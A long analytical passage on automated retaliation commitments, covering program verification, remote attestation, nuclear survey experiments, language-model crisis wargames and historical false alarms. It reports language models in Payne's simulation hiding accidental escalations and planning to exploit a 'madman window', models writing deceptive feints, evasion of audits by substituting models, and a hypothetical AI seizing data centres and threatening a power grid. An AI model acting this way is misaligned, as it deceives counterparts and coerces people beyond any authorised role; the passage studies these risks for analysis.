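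Language models can already read simple strategy programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random.

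Newer models would probably score higher, but a short strategy program is much easier to read than a trained neural network. The program's writer may also want to mislead the reader. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for ten rounds of play, and each model could read its opponent's previous program. Only the models told to deceive wrote feints, and they did not do much better than their opponents.

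### Could AI systems commit better than people?

Nobody can read a head of state's intentions directly, but Clifton points out that AGIs could copy themselves and let rivals examine the copies until the rivals understood what commitments were in place. AGIs could also perform a "value handshake" by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might still fight. Building a more transparent successor could take so much time and effort that an AGI might fall dangerously behind its rivals. Early systems might also learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to redesign themselves or inspect one another. Even very advanced systems could face a computational limit, because if a system's willingness to fight depends on too many details to summarise, a rival can learn about it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation.

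Better proof does not solve the problem of incompatible commitments. Clifton suggests that agents could address it by agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as a different bargaining procedure to use if their commitments clash, and another if that fails.

Automated retaliation may be most dangerous in the early period that Clifton describes. Building a simple device that strikes back takes much less skill than mutual inspection, so AI systems might learn to make threats well before they can make credible peace agreements. This is an inference from Clifton's and Leskelä's arguments, and nobody has tested it.

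### Is this the program that is really running?

The main technical objection is that B cannot easily know whether the program A showed it is the one that controls the weapons. A could display a severe retaliation program and run a harmless one. That could deter B without the risk of an accident, but B might expect the deception and ignore the display. Tennenholtz's model avoids this problem because a shared computer runs the programs that the players submit, but two hostile AI systems would probably have no such computer.

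Duclaux and colleagues study program games in which the programs get only partial information about each other. They call a deviation undetectable if a player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can always do this, whatever action they want to switch to, the equilibria in pure strategies, in which players choose without randomising, produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears, because each player could secretly switch to a program that defects.

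Testing gives B limited protection. If B sees only how A's program behaves in a set of tests, A can make the program behave differently everywhere else. Tests deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from a real attack, and an attack on a data centre may be hard to imitate.

Customers of AI companies face a milder form of this problem, since a company might charge for one model and run a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98 per cent accuracy when the models were entirely different. A company can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the model it charges for.

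Occasional substitution is especially hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a company that uses the wrong model for a small, random share of requests. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, so an auditor may mistake an ordinary difference for fraud. B would be worse off than the auditor, because A's retaliation program matters on only one occasion. A could run the advertised program for years and replace it in the hour after an attack, and no sample of its past behaviour would reveal this.

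### What secure hardware can prove

Secure hardware lets A prove more directly which program it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how an enclave, a sealed-off region of a processor, runs a program that even the operating system cannot read or change. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the exact program it has loaded and signs a document containing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. B checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. B can also supply a fresh random number for the processor to include, so that A cannot pass off an old document as new.

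Attestation ties a piece of code to a running program, which a mathematical proof about the code cannot do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving certain code safe does not show that the other agent is running it.

A could put a short retaliation program in an enclave and let B read every line of it, while keeping the rest of itself private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the hardware first measures a public program containing a safety check, and the developer's agent loads later.

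B would still have to trust a manufacturer such as Intel or Amazon, which may be on A's side. The enclave protects the program but not the sensors that feed it or the cable that connects it to a weapon, and A could cut that cable. Attestation shows that the program is running now, but A might still be able to switch it off later.

Tamper-resistant hardware could make a commitment harder to switch off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to AI chips, so that states and companies can make commitments that others can verify. Its examples include proving where chips are and limiting the computing power used to train a model. Early versions might be less secure.

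Equipment built for these purposes might not suit a retaliation commitment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that for verification, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody could interfere with many devices without leaving traces. A broken seal is useful evidence if an inspector can still respond to it, but if A breaks the seal after B's attack to stop its own retaliation, the evidence comes too late to matter. The design also allows the rules to be updated, so B would have to know who could issue an update cancelling the threat.

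### Showing the device without showing how to break it

An inspection thorough enough to convince B may also reveal how to disable the device. B would want to know where the weapon is, how it receives orders and which sensors set it off, and B could use all of this to plan an attack. Even the rule is sensitive, because B would learn from it how far it could go without triggering retaliation.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) model this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. It could find out by sending inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is country 2's weak point. Suppose that a sneak attack is worth 10 to country 1 if it hits the weak point and −15 if it hits the other place. Without an inspection, country 1 has an even chance of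 choosing correctly and would lose 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it can attack the weak point and gain 10.

Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection even if its army is strong. Both countries can reveal the whole truth in this model, but doing so is too dangerous. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes an offer that country 2 will reject if it is strong, and then they fight.

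DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device commits that side to an agreed settlement, which prevents it from exploiting what it learns. A side that submits a different device learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as under punishment. They say that such abilities are "inaccessible to current systems". Clifton has proposed a related arrangement in which copies of two AGIs inspect each other and report back only what the originals need to reach a bargain.

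Secure hardware can already do a small part of this. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) combines a certificate that a running program came from certain source code with a certificate that the same code passed an automated audit. A verifier can check both without seeing the code. Imamura's demonstration ran a security scanner on Python programs. In principle, A could use the method to prove that its program would retaliate against an attack without revealing the exact threshold. But the audit would have to test for the right property, and it would not show whether the missiles or malware that the program controls would work.

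### Threats without people

Believable commitments are useful to criminals and aggressors as well as peacemakers. Ransomware criminals, who lock a victim's files until the victim pays, would make more money if they could prove that payment would release the files. An aggressor with AI-controlled weapons could attach a believable threat to a long and complicated list of demands. If many AI systems in a network made such commitments, triggering a few could set off others, and the damage might spread far beyond the original dispute.

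A threat may also be believable only if no person can stop it, which gives its owner a reason to take people out of the decision. But keeping people in the decision does not guarantee much control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had about a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. This was an air defence system that people could override, not an automated retaliation commitment, but it shows that people may let a mistaken automatic decision stand even when they can stop it.

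### Locking in the mistakes

A lock that convinces B must stop A from changing the program after an attack. It also stops A from fixing a bug, unless the designers find a way to distinguish a real correction from an attempt to avoid retaliating. Attestation does not help, because it shows that A is running the program B read, including any mistakes they both missed. Mathematical proof can remove many coding errors, but only by checking the program against a specification. If the specification treats every loss of power as an attack, a program that follows it exactly will retaliate after an accidental power cut.

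The DAO, an investment fund run by code on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, was a program that its users could not easily change. Investors put money into it in 2016, and a few months later attackers found a bug and drained about $50 million. Ethereum's community eventually rescued the investors by changing the network itself, which went outside the fund's own rules.

The rescue was possible because the community could restore the lost money by rewriting a shared record. Nobody could reverse a retaliatory strike this way.

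## Whether automated threats deter better

A rival may inspect a retaliation mechanism, believe it will work, and still attack. There is little historical evidence of how likely this is, because no state is known to have threatened another with an automated launch system. The available evidence comes from survey experiments with people and simulated crises between language models.

### An invasion of Estonia

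Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. Sceptics think nuclear blackmail fails because the target can retaliate, so nobody believes the blackmailer. Schwartz and Horowitz used a story set in 2030 to test whether automation would make such blackmail more believable.

In the story, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin keeps the final decision in one version, while in the other, artificial intelligence launches the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both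 versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is switched on.

This hypothetical machine is more dangerous than Perimeter because it would launch a nuclear weapon in response to conventional ones, based on early-warning data alone.

The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said how strongly they would support Britain joining an attack that crossed it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

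In their first study, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each of 800 members of the British public one kind of threat. One sentence said that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They worried that this had made the contrast too stark, since a real system might have an override, so they removed it and the matching sentence about Putin for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because the group was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

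| Effect of automating the threat | Public, stark wording | Public, milder wording | MPs, milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of nuclear use by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

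In the first study, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary threat. But between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to NATO's promise to defend Estonia and to a suspicion that Putin was bluffing.

Among the public, the finding about credibility is more reliable because it held up without the sentence most likely to have inflated it. The evidence that automation makes people readier to back down is weaker. In the second study, the difference was in the same direction but small enough, given the uncertainty, to be due to chance.

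Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to backfire on Russia in the longer run by making the British public feel more threatened, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. The first study found no significant effect on any of these. Any explicit nuclear threat may have alarmed people so much that automating it made little difference.

### Why the MPs answered differently

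The theory behind the experiment is that automation makes a threat more credible, and that this added credibility makes the target back down. The MPs' answers do not fit this theory. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, but were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the risk of nuclear war when a machine was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. That uncertainty might have led them to back down to avoid the worst outcome, even if their best guess had not changed. Alternatively, they may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The data don't directly support either explanation, though a survey could test the first by asking for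 a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Chance may also have affected the results. A study of 117 people can easily miss a moderate change in credibility. The result for willingness to back down had a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in fifty if automation had no effect. That is reasonable evidence, but the researchers tested three outcomes, and a strict correction for this could leave the result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

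The MPs' results are harder to reconcile with those of the second public sample than with those of the first, because the MPs and the second sample both read the milder wording. The second sample found the automated threat more credible but was not significantly readier to give in, while the MPs showed the reverse pattern. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reports simply that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, although only the first study found both effects.

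### When the target fears an accident

Fear of accidents weakens the assurance that complying will prevent the harm. In the first study, automation added 12.3 points to the expected chance of nuclear use after NATO crossed the line, and slightly more to the expected chance of mistaken use without any crossing. On these averages, automation made holding back no safer relative to going ahead. In Schelling's formula for threats that can go off by accident, the accident factor *a* for this added threat would be about one, so almost all of the added deterrence would be wasted.

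People in that study nevertheless became less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. This makes sense if the participants assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO gave way. If Russia left it running to guard its conquest, NATO would have surrendered Estonia and would still face the risk of an accident. The coercer therefore needs to convince the target that it will switch the machine off, which is difficult if the threat works because nobody can switch it off.

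The MPs did not expect more accidents from the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have had more faith that a state would test such a system thoroughly before using it. If political leaders share that faith, they may be more willing to adopt such a system than the public's fears would suggest.

### What the survey leaves out

Participants in the experiment had no allies to consult, no intelligence to question and no cities at risk. MPs are closer to real decisions than the public is, but most of them are not nuclear experts and would not take part in the decision. The public's answers still matter to some extent, because leaders take account of voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. The differences between the two versions of the story are also more trustworthy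 than the absolute numbers, since both groups answered under the same artificial conditions.

The story also takes it as given that Putin has switched the machine on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government might doubt this, which could weaken the threat, and they leave the question to later research. They suggest that a government would consider direct intelligence, the stakes and the leader's appetite for risk. A claim to have activated such a system would be harder to believe in a minor dispute, because few leaders would run so large a risk for so little. The story is also more believable because Russia has already built a partly automated system, and the same announcement from another country might meet more doubt.

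### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The survey measured how people respond to a machine's threat, while *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models respond to threats from one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total.

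One of the fictional states had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions described in words, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

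Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent de-escalate. Payne examined 268 actions at the nuclear level, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to using them, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent. The rate was lower once a model had reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, at 18 per cent according to the paper's main text or 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) according to an appendix. Models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up, so its opponents learned to discount them.

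These figures measure compellence better than deterrence. A deterrent threat succeeds if the rival stays where it is, but Payne's count of conditional threats groups rivals that held steady with those that escalated. If one side threatened to strike in response to a further advance and the other stopped advancing without pulling back, the threat would count as a failure. The 25 per cent figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate of de-escalation after conventional moves.

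Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which believable threats speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high credibility played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, turned nuclear on the first turn. Three games are too few to establish a rule, and the first two probably differed because of what each model was believed to be committed to. GPT-5.2 was credible mainly about its own restraint, and in games without a deadline the other models took advantage of this and beat it every time.

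Automated retaliation could still provoke the attack it is meant to deter. The strike-and-answer game assumes that a rival will hold back if it believes the threat. But a rival that believes the threat and expects a clash anyway may prefer to strike first and harder.

### Accidents in the simulation

Payne built accidents into the rules. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The program told the affected model that the escalation was an accident, but showed the opponent only the more severe action.

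Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Before the accidental attacks, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and, in the other, a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program raised both choices to the top of the ladder.

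No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Opponents generally took the accidents as signs that the model was aggressive or unreliable. Some models planned to exploit the misunderstanding. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this gave it a "'madman' window".

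If an AI system's retaliation mechanism fired by mistake, the system would have a strong reason to explain what had happened, but a rival that had seen systems exploit accidents in this way would have little reason to believe the explanation. The simulation does not show how often such a mistake would happen, because Payne chose the accident rates. The simulated accidents also made a deliberate action worse, whereas a false alarm can start retaliation when neither side has done anything.

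### How far the rules produce the result

The scoring in Payne's game may explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Backing down after a nuclear threat therefore usually meant losing territory. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession at any point in the tournament. The most peaceful action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

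League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, at first got much calmer results from a game in which AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The game involved a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

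This suggests that the goal matters more than the arsenal, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They say they cannot tell whether the game's objectives or the models' own dispositions cause the escalation. They also do not know whether the missing goals or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's.

Other crisis games have produced mixed results too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably but rarely used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

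Jensen and colleagues instead tested eight models without an opponent, giving them standalone multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collecting about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 underlying scenarios concerned a crisis in which the model had to recommend a response, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. In these scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

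Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but it reached the level of a tactical strike in 64 per cent of its games against Payne's other models and itself. Part of the gap arises because the 64 per cent counts games rather than decisions, and a game is included if the model reaches that level even once in dozens of turns. The rest could come from the opponent, the deadlines or the scoring, but no study has yet varied these one at a time.

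The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Answers also varied by country. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may reflect real military doctrine.

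Even the language of the prompt can change the result. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The paper notes that all of Payne's games were in English.

This instability gives a rival less reason to believe a threat made by a language model that decides afresh each time. An owner who wanted firm deterrence would therefore have a reason to replace the model's judgement with a fixed rule, but the model could then no longer decide against retaliating.

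Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should use a wargame run with language models to guide policy or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The danger is greatest when a model both plays a side and rules on what happens next, because its output then determines the simulated world as well as its move. Payne's game used fixed rules to determine results, which avoids part of this problem but makes the choice of rules more important. Matlin thinks open-ended wargames are useful for exposing failures in AI systems that might influence real decisions. Payne's finding that models concealed their accidents is useful in that way, even if the rate of nuclear use is an artefact of the scoring.

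### The experiment nobody has run

In the Estonian story, people faced a machine that belonged to another state, and trusted intelligence agencies vouched for it. In Payne's games, AI systems played against each other but could not bind themselves to their threats. A model could announce that it would retaliate and then do something else on its turn. On average, the models' actions matched their announcements only about 70 per cent of the time.

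Neither study tests a verified, irrevocable mechanism between two AI systems. A closer test would let one model install a retaliation rule it could not cancel and let the other read the rule before moving. Researchers could compare the rule with a plain promise to retaliate, then vary the chance of a false alarm to see when the rule does more harm than good. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the experiment most similar in design, in which models wrote programs and read each other's, but the players competed for points in a prisoner's dilemma and could not cripple one another.

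Even that test would have limits, because a model may respond differently to a simulated loss than to a threat to something it cares about. The argument that automation improves deterrence between AI systems therefore still rests mainly on game theory, with some support from what people say they would do when facing a machine deployed by a human enemy.

### Better threats for aggressors

Advocates of automated retaliation, including those who proposed an American "dead hand", usually want to guarantee that a defender will answer a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an aggressor could use the same technology to protect a conquest. In their experiment, the machine deterred other countries from helping the victim of a Russian invasion.

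Automation may even help aggressors more than defenders, because a threat to start a nuclear war over conquered land is much harder to believe than a threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own territory. The defender's threat is already fairly credible, so automating it adds little. During the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite the war as a case in which this strategy failed, and an aggressor that automated its threat would be trying to make the strategy work.

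An aggressor can also avoid the difficulties of compellence by seizing the territory first and setting the machine to guard it. The defenders then have to choose whether to set it off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their scenario could count as either deterrence or compellence.

Official promises offer uncertain protection. Jensen and colleagues write that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge. A state that wanted to use automation for blackmail would have to break the promise openly anyway, because a system its rivals didn't know about would not frighten them.

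The MPs did not find the automated threat more credible, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage would be large. But they were still less willing to help Estonia, and an aggressor would care more about that than about their estimates of the risk. An AI system could try the same strategy by seizing a rival's data centres and binding itself to wreck the power grid if anyone tried to take them back. The rival would have to weigh the loss of its data centres against the damage to everyone who depends on the grid.

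## False alarms and how sure the trigger must be

A trigger can fail to fire after a real attack, or it can start retaliation when nobody has attacked. Lowering the trigger threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. In simple models, deterrence needs much less certainty of retaliation than a doomsday machine provides, so an owner can often use a cautious trigger and still deter attacks. Nuclear history includes repeated false alarms that might have set off an incautious trigger.

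### How likely retaliation has to be

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a group of states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. The model's two main quantities apply to any trigger. *R* is the probability of retaliation after a real attack. *F* is the probability of retaliation when the adversary has not attacked, whether the incident was an accident or someone else was responsible.

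Suppose an attacker gains *B* if its attack goes unanswered and loses *C* if the victim retaliates. Attacking then brings it, on average,

(1 − *R*)*B* − *RC*.

The attack is worth making only if this is more than zero, so the threat deters the attacker when

*R* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *C*).

In the strike-and-answer game, where *B* is 5 and *C* is 95, the threat works if *R* is at least 5/100, or 5 per cent. Raising *R* from 10 to 99 per cent would not change the attacker's decision, but it might require a much more sensitive trigger, which would raise *F*.

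False retaliation can also weaken deterrence. Aambø assumes that an adversary that holds back gets 0, but an unreliable trigger may retaliate against it anyway. If the adversary loses *FC* on average when it holds back, the condition becomes *R* ≥ (*B* + *FC*) / (*B* + *C*). With *F* at 12 per cent, *R* would have to be at least 16.4 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

An owner still has good reason to want more than the minimum. *R* is the chance of retaliation after the first strike has done its damage, and a successful strike may push it close to zero. If the strike has a 96 per cent chance of destroying the retaliatory weapon, *R* cannot exceed 4 per cent, however readily the trigger fires. Automation helps only if the strike would otherwise prevent retaliation by killing the people who give the order or cutting their communications. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp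 and Scharre, 2024) describes Perimeter as insurance against such a strike.

The attacker may also misjudge the consequences. If it thinks it would lose 20 from retaliation instead of 95, *R* has to be at least 20 per cent. If it thinks the prize is worth 50 instead of 5, *R* has to be at least 34 per cent. It may also underestimate *R* itself. An owner who cannot be sure what a rival believes therefore needs a margin of safety, but in these examples *R* can still be far below 100 per cent. A rival that thinks it would lose little from almost any retaliation might attack even if *R* were close to 100 per cent.

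### What an alarm is worth

If attacks are rare enough, most alarms from even an accurate sensor are false. Suppose a trigger checks its sensor at regular intervals, and an attack is under way at one check in 10,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm at 0.1 per cent of the other checks.

In ten million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its 10,989 alarms would be real.

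| What sets off the trigger | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors that agree but share a rare fault | 980 | 1,010 | 49% |

Requiring two independent sensors to agree removes nearly all false alarms, because both would be wrong by chance in only one check in a million. The last row adds a fault that makes both sensors report an attack in one check in 10,000. This fault is ten times rarer than an ordinary false alarm from one sensor, but it causes about a hundred times as many joint false alarms as chance does. Making either sensor more accurate would not remove this fault. The calculation covers only accidental errors. A rival that deceived both sensors could make them agree whenever it chose.

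An alarm is more likely to be right when an attack is more likely. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to one check in 100, an alarm from a single sensor would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Successful deterrence makes attacks rarer, so a larger share of alarms are false. If attacks became ten times rarer than in the original example, a single sensor's alarm would be right only about 1 per cent of the time.

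Real warning systems have raised many alarms, none caused by an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the United States Senate, covers the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. American satellites detected the heat of missile engines, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. The system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so officers spent much of their time ruling out these other sources.

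In those 18 months they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They convened a more serious "threat assessment conference" four times and never reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. A machine that retaliated each time they met to evaluate a possible threat would have fired almost twice a week.

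Two of the four serious cases began inside the warning system, and the other two began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile from a submarine. This was probably the false alarm in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The White House military aide William Odom heard that a missile was coming from off the coast of Oregon and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and the predicted path of one looked unusual.

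### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for missile attacks, displayed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow entered the live warning display. The false attack also appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board.

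According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, staff were sceptical of the alarm from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. They contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting any missiles. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev later wrote to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

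A faulty 46-cent computer chip probably caused the next serious false warning. NORAD continually sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD's staff said they had no sign of a launch, but Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed a large attack by land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display also showed an attack.

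In these two cases, the satellites and radars worked properly, and the errors arose in the equipment that processed the warnings and passed them on. Two independent sensors provide little protection if signals from both reach the trigger through the same faulty computer.

In 1980 the staff had three reasons to reject the warning. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The last two reasons would have been much less useful in 1979, when the simulation made several displays show a realistic attack at once. The same problem could arise with an AI system's trigger if its engineers tested it with realistic simulated attacks.

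Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data correctly and could have stopped any response. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that officials might have reacted more strongly if the false warning had come during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. An automatic trigger would have lacked the human check on which Hart and Goldwater based their conclusion.

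The incidents also show how hard it is to estimate *F*. NORAD thought its computers and communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these errors before June 1980. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert. An owner might likewise run a retaliation trigger for years without learning how often it would fire by mistake.

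In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom opposed launching missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said that the system gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a siren and a large red screen that flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. According to Depp and Scharre, he thought the number of missiles was suspiciously low, and ground radars had not detected them.

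*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the usual lesson that the alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. Podvig had already given reasons to doubt this in a 2022 post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He accepts Petrov's account and thinks Petrov deserves the praise, but argues that he did not literally avert a nuclear war.

The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and there were at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's post. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. Even if none had, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

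If Podvig is right, an AI doing Petrov's job would have sent a false report to its superiors, but the war would still not have started. The usual lesson of Petrov's case applies to a machine that can retaliate on satellite data alone. Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that political tension was high at the time, which could have made a false report more believable.

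It is also uncertain how dangerous the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident was. American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian computers classified it as a combat missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message apparently did not reach the radar operators.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects differing accounts of what followed the launch. The American writer Peter Vincent Pry called the episode the "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, and that officials may have staged the scene with the briefcase the next day. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

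Yeltsin had a political reason to exaggerate, since the story reminded the West of Russia's nuclear power. Podvig also says the system does not launch in response to a single missile, so his low rating seems more plausible than Pry's description. The incident is still a clear case of a sensor detecting a real object and a computer misclassifying it. Better radar might not have helped, because the operators had not received a message from Norway.

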